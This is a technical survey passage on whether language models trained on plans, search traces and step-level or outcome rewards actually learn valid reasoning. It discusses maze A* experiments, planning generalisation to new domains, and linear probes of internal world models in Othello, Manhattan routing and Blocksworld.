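Fine-tuning suits a small model that has to solve many similar problems under rules that seldom change. It is riskier when the next task will have different rules, because fine-tuned planners often fail in new domains. Prompting suits cases where the rules change often, the task comes up too rarely to justify a training run, or the model already follows rules given in the prompt. It is worth trying seriously before paying for training, including with prompts written by a stronger model.

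A run-time checker is the best choice where a single invalid step is unacceptable, provided that the rules are formalised and the checker can see the current state. Trainers who use a formal checker to judge steps can often keep it running after training. Step-level training is then no longer needed to ensure validity, but it saves time and tokens because the checker rejects fewer attempts. Training matters more for validity when the checker is too slow to run on every request, or when the model will be used where nobody can supply the exact state.

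## Behavioural tests: valid steps, right answers and new problems

Since a high score on familiar problems doesn't show that a model has internalised the rules, a better test changes something about the problem and examines the steps as well as the answer. For Blocksworld, such tests might look like this:

| What changes | Example | Behaviour that would suggest internalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the arrangement | The model notes where every block is before each move | The notes are correct whenever the plan works |
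| Length | Ten blocks, after training on three to five | The moves are still valid |
| Names | "Clear" becomes "p3" | Validity hardly drops |
| Domain | Parcel delivery, with its rules in the prompt | The model obeys preconditions that it never met in training |

Missing the goal is weaker evidence against internalisation than making an illegal move, since a model can know the rules and still plan badly.

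### Right paths after invalid traces

The first test needs a trace that is separate from the answer and that a program can check. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, obtained one from mazes. Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some of them walls, and the answer is a path from a start cell to a goal cell. The trace is a log of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells that it has explored. It gives each cell $n$ on the open list the value

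$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It then moves the cell with the lowest value to the closed list, adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, and repeats until it closes the goal.

Every entry in the log is therefore a step that must follow explicit rules. For example, the model may not close a cell that isn't on the open list. The researchers' checker replays the log and rejects it as soon as a step breaks a rule, or if the log leads to a different path from the one in the answer. It doesn't require the model to pick the cell with the lowest value each time, so a log that passes follows the rules but isn't necessarily a faithful run of A*.

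The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, which rules out influence from earlier training. One model learned from 500,000 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops. Another learned from 500,000 "Searchformer-style" mazes, whose randomly placed walls leave loops and open areas. The Wilson model solved 79.9% of 1,000 new mazes of its own type, and 97.7% of those right answers had a valid trace. The Searchformer-style model solved 56.2% of its mazes, but nearly a fifth of its right answers followed an invalid trace.

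For a harder test with longer problems, the researchers trained another model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* logs were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long.

| Length of the A* log | Mazes solved | Valid traces among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 tokens, as in training | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 tokens | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 tokens | 16.2% | 51.8% |

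Some decline is inevitable, because a longer log has more places for an error. But if the error rate per token were the same at every length, validity would fall only from 87.9% at about 2,250 tokens to about 78% at 4,250. The observed figure is much lower, even allowing for the small sample of about 80 right answers, so the model also became less reliable at each step. Part of the reason may be that language models often perform poorly on texts longer than any they trained on, whatever the subject.

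That explanation doesn't account for the results of a model trained on Wilson mazes, which solved only five of 100 grids that contained no maze. A* would solve these grids almost immediately. In many of the other cases, the model generated text until it reached its length limit.

### Traces from the wrong maze

If valid traces help a model because they teach it a procedure, irrelevant traces should not help. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by shuffling the traces in the training data, so that each maze kept its own correct path but was paired with the search trace of another maze. The table gives the share of mazes solved. The depth-first mazes have no loops, and the Drunkard mazes resemble caves.

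| Training data | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

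The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they matched or beat the models trained on correct traces on almost every test. A second run of the Searchformer-style comparison, with different starting parameters, gave the same ranking on every type of maze. Traces clearly help, since the model trained on paths alone did very badly, but in this experiment they did not have to match the maze they were paired with.

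With 50,000 Wilson mazes, swapping a small share of the traces for the other kind lowered accuracy, but as the share grew, accuracy recovered and eventually matched or exceeded the original level. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A trace of any regular form may simply give the model more computation before it outputs a path, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

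The result is less general than it first appears. In an appendix experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model about twenty times as large, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the search log written in English.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
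| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The paper describes these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, although this time training on correct traces worked better than training on swapped ones for every type of maze. Every right answer on Wilson and depth-first mazes also had a valid trace, even though the model had never trained on depth-first mazes. On Drunkard mazes, only 33.7% of right answers had a valid trace, and training on paths alone worked best. So this model could still follow the procedure on unfamiliar mazes without loops, but mostly failed to follow it on mazes with loops.

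Together, the two experiments show that training on invalid steps can increase a model's correct answers as much as training on valid ones. A rise in correct answers after training on valid steps is therefore not evidence that the model's own steps are valid.

### What outcome rewards leave undone

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained each of the two original maze models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on 10,000 new mazes of the type it was first trained on, rewarding only the final path. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

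| Model, tested on its own type of maze | Mazes solved | Valid traces among right answers | Solved with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, before | 79.9% | 97.1% | 77.6% |
| Wilson, after | 89.6% | 98.2% | 88.0% |
| Searchformer-style, before | 56.2% | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| Searchformer-style, after | 89.1% | 43.4% | 38.7% |

For the Searchformer-style model, the share of right answers with a valid trace fell by almost half. Most of that fall comes from mazes the model newly learned to solve. Right answers with an invalid trace rose from about 11% of all mazes to 50%, while fully valid solutions dropped by only 7 percentage points. The main new fault was a plain rule violation, closing a cell that wasn't on the open list. Across all five types of maze, the share of traces with this as their first error rose from 18.0% to 40.2%.

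It isn't clear why this didn't happen to the Wilson model. Its traces were nearly all valid to begin with, and outcome rewards may strengthen whatever way of reaching the path already works. Results from models trained on partly swapped data are consistent with that idea. GRPO raised validity on Wilson mazes from 84.9% to 91.9% when a quarter of the training traces were swapped, but lowered it from 30.3% to 13.2% when three quarters were.

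Chance may also play a part, since each of these reinforcement learning results comes from one run. Validity varied considerably between training runs even before GRPO. The second Searchformer-style run has a reported validity of 58.9% on its own mazes, compared with 81.1% for the first. (The second figure may be a share of all mazes, since it closely follows the model's accuracy. In that case it would correspond to about 91% of right answers.)

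GRPO did not reward steps in this experiment. A correct path received the same reward whether or not the trace before it was valid, so the results are not evidence against rewarding steps. They show the limits of an outcome reward and give a reason to try rewarding the trace.

Other studies of outcome rewards report improvements, but not in validity itself. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports that such training made each step in GSM8K traces more coherent with the next, as judged by a language model, but warns that local coherence does not establish validity. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the one statement that follows from the given facts in logic puzzles with invented words. They built the wrong options by removing or altering a single fact in an otherwise complete proof, which leaves few shortcuts. Rewarding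 answers alone was enough to reach 90% accuracy on deeper proofs. However, by the trend they fitted, doubling the depth took about twice as much training for puzzles with only if-then rules, and about six times as much for puzzles that also used "and", "or", "not" and "all".

The same training raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning by up to 10.66 points. But accuracy measures only how many answers were right, so this gain doesn't show whether the reasoning behind those answers was valid.

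On many tasks, a model's answer hardly depends on its written steps. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with outcome rewards. They measured whether the model's probability for its answer changed when they cut the reasoning off at successive points, and whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. The first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Adding rewards for the two measures raised them without reducing accuracy. Training can therefore improve these properties of the reasoning by rewarding them, though neither measure tests whether the steps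 are valid.

### Rewarding steps, then checking them on new problems

Few studies reward steps directly and then measure their validity on problems unlike those in training. The clearest example is *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026). In its method, PRoSFI, the model writes each step in English and adds a structured record of the earlier statements the step relies on, the rule it applies and its conclusion in formal logic. An automatic prover then tests whether each conclusion follows. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 if every step passes and 0.3 if any step fails. A wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1, whether or not its steps pass.

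The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 problems from ProverQA, a set of synthetic logic problems, and compared PRoSFI with an ordinary outcome reward. They also trained models on Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. A language model judged whether the whole line of reasoning was sound. Their soundness score is the share of all problems solved correctly with sound reasoning. The table shows this score divided by accuracy, which gives the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning.

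| Test | Accuracy, outcome reward | Sound among right answers | Accuracy, PRoSFI | Sound among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA, hard | 91.3% | 24% | 93.0% | 82% |
| ProverQA, harder than in training | 87.0% | 14% | 91.9% | 61% |
| Seven characters, as in training | 95.1% | 57% | 98.6% | 88% |
| Eight characters, not in training | 94.3% | 51% | 97.4% | 83% |

These gains were large and carried over to harder problems. On Knights and Knaves, the model lost only about 5 points of soundness when the puzzles were larger than any in training. On ProverQA, it lost about 20 points but still scored far higher than the model trained on outcomes.

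The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. First, the judge was a language model rather than a formal checker, because the structured records may leave out parts of the argument. Second, the outcome-trained model reasoned in free prose, while the other model wrote numbered steps with named rules, which the judge may be more likely to approve. Training a model on outcomes but making it write the same structured records would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the format. The new problems are longer and harder than the old ones but use the same kinds of inference, so the study doesn't test new rules.

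Other work on step rewards omits one half of the test or the other. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards proofs that Lean accepts, and applies the reward only to the proof part of the response. The method raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six logic benchmarks from 90.0% to 96.5%, but the main results count only answers. The paper also reports that Lean accepted 42.3% of proofs at first and 76.4% after several rounds of repair using Lean's error messages. It lacks the same figures for a model trained on outcomes, so these are weak evidence of what the step rewards taught. Before any repair, rewarding the proofs added only about 1 point of accuracy to ordinary GRPO.

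There is very little direct evidence that step rewards produce valid reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Verifiable process supervision made models' claims about chess and arithmetic more accurate on the kinds of problem they had trained on. Palandye and colleagues examined traces only on GSM8K, the source of their training problems. In RLVP, Li and Shi counted violations of the same rules that they had penalised in training.

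### New names and new domains

The most demanding test of planning comes from Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. They generated 40,000 planning problems with valid plans in ten domains, including Blocksworld, and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to write a plan from a domain's rules and a problem. On 1,000 new problems from the same domains, VAL accepted 82.9% of the model's plans. The acceptance rate ranged from 16% in a domain about directing satellites to 100% in two others.

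They then trained three variants. In the first, every problem had its own meaningless names for objects, actions and predicates, such as "a_0" and "p_3". The second used the original names but stripped time stamps and brackets from the plans. The third started from a short round of training in this compact format and continued with GRPO, using VAL as the source of reward. A valid plan earned 1, a legal plan that missed the goal 0.1, and a plan with an unmet precondition −0.1. (Anything else, such as a syntax error, earned 0.)

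| Training | Average of ten domains | Blocksworld | Maintenance | Two unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 82.9% | 90% | 98% | 0% |
| Supervised, meaningless names | 71.4% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised, compact format | 72.2% | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Compact format, then VAL rewards | 78.1% | 92% | 98% | 0% |

The average fell by 11.5 points with meaningless names. The researchers renamed the symbols in training as well as in testing, so the figure shows how well a model can learn without helpful names. It doesn't show the effect of renaming them only after training, which would be a stricter test. The results for single domains also need caution because they vary so much. A change in punctuation cut the Blocksworld score from 90% to 4%, and even the ordinary model scored 96%, 50% and 90% there after successive passes through the data. Each variant had only one training run.

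The VAL reward gives 1 to Blocksworld plan P1, 0.1 to P3, and −0.1 to P2 and P4. The resulting advantages are +1.70 for P1, −0.27 for P3, and −0.71 for P2 and P4, so the reward sensibly penalises the legal failure, P3, less than the two illegal plans. In familiar domains, training with this reward raised the average above that of longer supervised training in the same format.

The zeros in the last column come from 500 problems in Rover and Briefcase, two domains absent from training. No variant produced a valid plan for any of them. Belcamino and colleagues inspected the plans and found that they failed mainly by going round in loops or wandering without approaching the goal, like longer versions of P3. The plans' syntax was correct, and unmet preconditions were relatively rare.

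In new domains, the models seem to have mostly respected the preconditions of unfamiliar actions, but they could not work out which valid actions would lead towards the goal. This reading is tentative because the researchers don't report how many violations occurred. It also doesn't support penalising invalid steps in particular, since the purely supervised models, which never received a penalty, showed the same pattern. If valid steps were already common in new domains, the models lacked skill at search, which a penalty for invalid steps doesn't teach.

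These zeros seem to conflict with PDDL-INSTRUCT, which claims success on unseen domains. One explanation, noted earlier, is that some of PDDL-INSTRUCT's test domains were not new to the model. If so, its scores should be compared with the 82.9%. Belcamino and colleagues cite it only for gains within trained domains.

The other possibility is that PDDL-INSTRUCT does transfer better. Its model has 8 billion parameters rather than 1.7 billion, and writes out the state before and after every action instead of only a list of moves. Tracking the state could help a model detect that it has returned to an earlier position. Training a model with this method on a published list of domains and testing it on Rover and Briefcase would settle whether the method generalises as claimed, which is so far unproven.

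### Rules that change after training

A milder change keeps the task but alters one of its rules. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) used such changes to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on outcomes. One task was a card game in which the model uses arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was navigating city streets, with commands given as compass directions in training and as "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the new rule in both tasks.

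| Text version, with the changed rule | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, problems solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The collapse after supervised training is large, but the gains from reinforcement learning are modest, especially in the card game. Later work traces much of the difference to the training data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the supervised examples contained no long chains of reasoning. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A fine-tuned Qwen model solved none of the puzzles when told to write "1" instead of "up", but it solved 93% when they accepted the old commands despite the new instructions. The model could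 still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

When the commands in the training examples were replaced with random words, the same model solved 84–92% of puzzles with unfamiliar commands. This did not help with bigger puzzles, but adding written reasoning to the examples did. With both changes, supervised training beat reinforcement learning on every test except a card game with five cards. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of supervised training, because the reasoning examples came from a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on each task.

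The same dependence appears in the most recent reply, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026). Hou, Zhang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually uses several solutions to each problem, while supervised training uses one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of task. Supervised training generalised about as well as reinforcement learning when both used the same number of solutions, about 138,000. It did better still when 10% of the solutions came from a larger model. The other 90% came from the model trained with reinforcement learning, so this is more a way of copying the benefits of reinforcement learning than a replacement for it.

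About 98,000 of those solutions had wrong final answers, but including them improved performance on the other tasks. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of them still contained correct steps. If so, using a step checker to keep those steps and discard the rest could work better, but they did not test this. Like the other studies of changed rules, theirs measured success on the task, not the validity of the reasoning.

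The practical lesson for training on step verdicts is to vary the names and rules in the training problems, so that the model has to read them. This is probably necessary for transfer, but not sufficient. In one variant, Belcamino and colleagues gave every problem its own names, and the model still solved no problems in the two new domains. Ten training domains may be too few for a model to learn to plan under rules it has only just read.

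## What the trained models represent inside

When a maze-solving model closes a cell that isn't on the open list, it may not have encoded the list correctly, or it may have done so and still given the illegal step the highest probability. The trace looks the same in both cases, so researchers also examine the model's internal activations.

### Linear probes

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the hand is empty, it computes

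$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds one weight for each of them, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Researchers leave the model unchanged and run it on texts for which they know the answer. They fit $w$ and $b$ on some of these texts and test the probe on the rest.

A probe that does well on new texts shows that the activations contain the answer in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. It does not show that the model uses this information, which may not affect later layers, or that training put it there, since even a network with random parameters preserves some information about its input. A probe that does badly is also hard to interpret, because the activations may contain the information in a more complicated form.

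### The board inside an Othello model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns to place discs, and every move must trap and flip at least one opposing disc. The network saw only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. After training, its first choice of next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it, the rate was 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

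The researchers then used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe, with one intermediate layer, got as few as 1.7% wrong, but still more than 25% on the untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers altered its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, which is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than the probe's accuracy is.

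The linear probes had failed because the researchers labelled the discs by colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe works if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so a disc that is "mine" at one move is "yours" at the next, and a linear probe for colour cannot make that switch because it only computes a weighted sum. Using the same labels as Nanda and colleagues, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) could read the board even from a single-layer model in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*.

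The earlier evidence from chess is less direct. According to Li and colleagues, Toshniwal and colleagues used the predictions of a model trained on chess moves to infer in 2021 that it was tracking the board. Legal moves alone can be misleading evidence. Fauber (2024), in *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on a million chess positions, each with a legal move. The model nearly always proposed legal moves in ordinary positions, but only about 60% of the time in puzzles that called for an immediate check or checkmate. The training and test sets came from a collection of 10 million examples with only about 80,000 different combinations of position and move, so the model had probably seen most of the ordinary test positions during training.

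### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explain why even new test positions may not reveal a faulty model. They imagine a version of Connect-4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, where a move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, would choose a legal move more than 99% of the time.

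They therefore test longer continuations in two ways, counting a continuation as allowed if the model gives every token in it a probability above 0.01. Their compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows exactly the same continuations after both. In Blocksworld, for example, picking up B and putting it down again should not change what can follow. Their distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the right continuations after each. For example, it should allow "Pick up A" once C is on the table, but not while C is on A.

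Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on driving directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and some from random walks. In the detour test, they sometimes replaced the model's turn with a different legal one and let it continue.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection found by linear probe | Compression test passed | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
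|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time, and a probe could usually identify its current location, but it rarely recovered from detours. Even the random-walk model failed half of the compression tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from its directions, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Adding random errors to correct directions at the same rate distorted the map far less, so occasional mistakes alone don't explain these flaws.

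The 0.01 threshold may exaggerate the problem in the distinction test. A model trained on shortest routes is likely to give a legal but pointless turn a very low probability, which counts against it even if its map is correct. The detours are stronger evidence of a faulty map, because the model started from a real intersection and then wrote turns that don't exist.

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the Othello models of Li and colleagues. The model trained on random games did well on both tests and coped when the researchers forced unexpected moves. The model trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as they forced one. Good players make only a few of the legal moves, so their games provide less information about the rules.

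### Planners that learned only from valid plans

Emami and colleagues tested whether this also holds for a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned gemma2-9b-instruct, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, on valid plans from Blocksworld and a simplified version of Logistics, using three training sets of equal size. The first contained random walks of two to five legal moves, with the final state as the goal. The second contained random walks built the same way, except that they never returned to an earlier state. The third contained "optimal" plans from a standard planning program.

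The Blocksworld problems had three to five blocks. On new problems of this size, the model produced valid plans 97–100% of the time, whichever training set it had learned from. The researchers then cut each valid plan off at a random point and listed every action that could be written next, legal or not. For each action, they recorded the model's activations and the average log-probability of the action's tokens.

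Linear probes separated valid from invalid actions in every version of the model. Their F1 score was close to 1 from the middle layers onwards, even though over 90% of the candidate actions were often invalid. Probes for individual facts were less consistent. They always detected whether the hand was empty, but did poorly at identifying which block was on which.

The probabilities gave a different result. The first two columns of figures below give the share of test plans in which every valid action was more probable than every invalid one. The other columns show how the models did on larger Blocksworld problems.

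| Training plans | Valid actions ranked first, Blocksworld | Valid actions ranked first, Logistics | Six blocks: goal reached | Six blocks: valid plans | Ten blocks: goal reached | Ten blocks: valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% | 0% | 72% | 0% | 58% |
| Loop-free walks | 36% | 33% | 53% | 53% | 0% | 4% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 4% | 59% | 64% | 6% | 10% |

The 9% is consistent with a model that usually follows the rules. Suppose that after "unstack C from A" it gives probability 0.998 to "put down C", 0.0006 and 0.0004 to the two legal stacking moves, and 0.001 to the illegal "pick up A". Legal moves have 99.9% of the probability, so the semantic loss would be almost zero. But the illegal move ranks above two legal ones, so the plan fails the ranking test. Training on optimal plans teaches the model to favour one good move but does little to teach it to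 rank the other legal moves above illegal ones. That ranking matters when the model is forced off its preferred path, as it was by the detours in Manhattan.

The gap between the probes and the probabilities shows that a model can encode a rule without applying it to its output. On problems with six to ten blocks, the random-walk model's probabilities largely stopped separating valid from invalid actions, while the probes still worked well. Having the model write out the state after each action, as in PDDL-INSTRUCT, did not reliably close the gap. With the states written out, the three ranking scores in Blocksworld became 83%, 20% and 19%.

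With six blocks, 72% of the random-walk model's plans were valid but none reached the goal, so it often followed the rules without planning well. It may have failed partly because it had trained on plans of at most five moves. If it also stopped early on the larger problems, it had fewer chances to break a rule, which would inflate its validity score. Emami and colleagues attribute better results on larger problems to the wider coverage of the loop-free walks, but the model trained on optimal plans did at least as well. Its results varied widely between training runs, so the difference between 53% and 59% means little.

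Emami and colleagues did not alter the activations to test whether the model used the information the probes detected. They report no probe scores for Gemma before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the encoding came from training on plans.

### Planning as path-finding

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, offer a theory of what each kind of training can recover. They treat planning as finding a path through a graph. In Blocksworld, each node is an arrangement of the blocks, and an edge joins two arrangements if one legal move, picking up a block and placing it, turns one into the other. Four blocks give 73 arrangements. A valid plan is a path to the goal, and an invalid operation is a jump between two nodes that no edge joins.

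To find a path, a model needs information about adjacency and reachability. Adjacency, $A[j,k]$, is 1 if a legal move leads from node $j$ to node $k$ and 0 otherwise. Reachability, $R[i,k]$, is 1 if some path leads from $k$ to the target $i$. A good next step has a 1 for both. The theory's main assumption is that the model's score for the next node $k$, $f(i,j)[k]$, depends only on the target $i$ and the current node $j$.

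Under this assumption, supervised fine-tuning reproduces the frequencies in its data. If 90 of 100 training paths towards a target leave a node by one move and 10 by another, the model assigns those moves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If a combination of target and current node never appears in the data, the theory allows any probabilities.

Policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, improve on this by generating new paths. When a correct path earns a reward of 1 and any other path earns 0, each update is the same as supervised training on the correct paths the model has just generated. As long as the outcome check rejects every path with an illegal step, these paths never contain one, so the scores of illegal steps keep falling even without a penalty.

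The drawback is that the model's outputs become less varied. Suppose two equally good moves each have a probability of 0.5. If one happens to appear more often in a batch, the update makes it more likely. Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, the model never moves back towards an even split, even after it reaches perfect accuracy. In their experiments, the model eventually wrote only one path for each pair of start and target, and its accuracy on new pairs declined. Penalising drift from the initial model preserved variety but limited accuracy.

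The paper's other algorithm, Q-learning, is common in game-playing programs but rare for language models. It trains the model to score each step as that step's reward plus the best score available for the next step. The paper uses Q-learning to test an explicit penalty for invalid steps, which none of the other studies in this section used.

With only an outcome reward, Q-learning fails. An illegal step costs nothing in itself and inherits the best score of the node it jumps to. For each target, the scores of all steps that stop short of it therefore become equal and contain no information about the graph. The step-level reward instead gives +1 for arriving at the target and −1 for every step without an edge. The scores then converge to

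$$f(i,j)[k]\;\to\;A[j,k]+R[i,k]-1.$$

A step scores 1 if it is legal and leaves the target reachable, 0 if it meets only one of these conditions, and −1 if it meets neither.

In Blocksworld, every arrangement can eventually lead to every other, so all legal moves score 1 and all illegal ones score 0. These scores separate legal from illegal moves but don't show which legal moves lead toward the goal. If C stands on A and the goal is A on B, moving C onto B scores as high as moving it to the table, even though C would then have to move off B. A model could therefore keep making moves that score 1 forever without reaching the goal. This can't happen in a graph without loops, where any series of steps that score 1 must end at the target. Discounting later rewards would favour shorter paths, but the analysis does not include a discount.

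The proof also requires training to keep trying every combination of target, current node and next node, including illegal ones. This is feasible with 100 nodes but not with all the texts a language model could write.

The experiments used single-layer transformers. On a random graph of 100 nodes, Q-learning with outcome rewards fell to almost zero accuracy. With step-level rewards, it matched policy gradient on the training pairs and did significantly better on new ones. In Blocksworld, Wang and colleagues could read the adjacency information from the trained parameters without a probe. Supervised training had missed some of the rarer moves, policy gradient recovered more of them, and Q-learning recovered nearly all. This is good evidence that a penalty for invalid steps can teach a small network which moves are legal. However, the researchers did not add the penalty to policy gradient,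 so the experiments don't show whether it would help GRPO.

### Sharpening or adding knowledge

In Wang and colleagues' theory, policy gradient learns only from correct paths that the model already sometimes writes. Researchers disagree about how far this limits reinforcement learning in larger models. If reinforcement learning only sharpens the model's existing probabilities, it makes likely moves more likely without changing how the moves rank. The new probabilities would be the old ones raised to a power $\alpha>1$ and rescaled to sum to 1. With $\alpha=2$, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

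Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this idea in chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and fine-tuned them on reasoning written as sequences of possible moves. They then used GRPO on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution. They analysed a 50-million-parameter model in detail. The best-fitting power was 1.35, but it explained only about 17% of the change in the move probabilities, so reinforcement learning did more than sharpen them uniformly.

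The effect of training depended on the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard ones, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already ranked first. This helps explain why larger models solved more puzzles at the first attempt after training, while the share they solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed.

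Reinforcement learning can make an unlikely move more likely without creating new knowledge. Even a move with a probability below 5% sometimes turns up in a group of attempts, and GRPO can then reinforce it. Models that were better at predicting human games before reinforcement learning also did better after it, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value. Both findings suggest that reinforcement learning mainly drew on what pretraining had supplied, even when it changed how the models ranked moves. Shen and colleagues calculated the probabilities among legal moves only, so the study cannot show whether the models also learned to avoid illegal moves.
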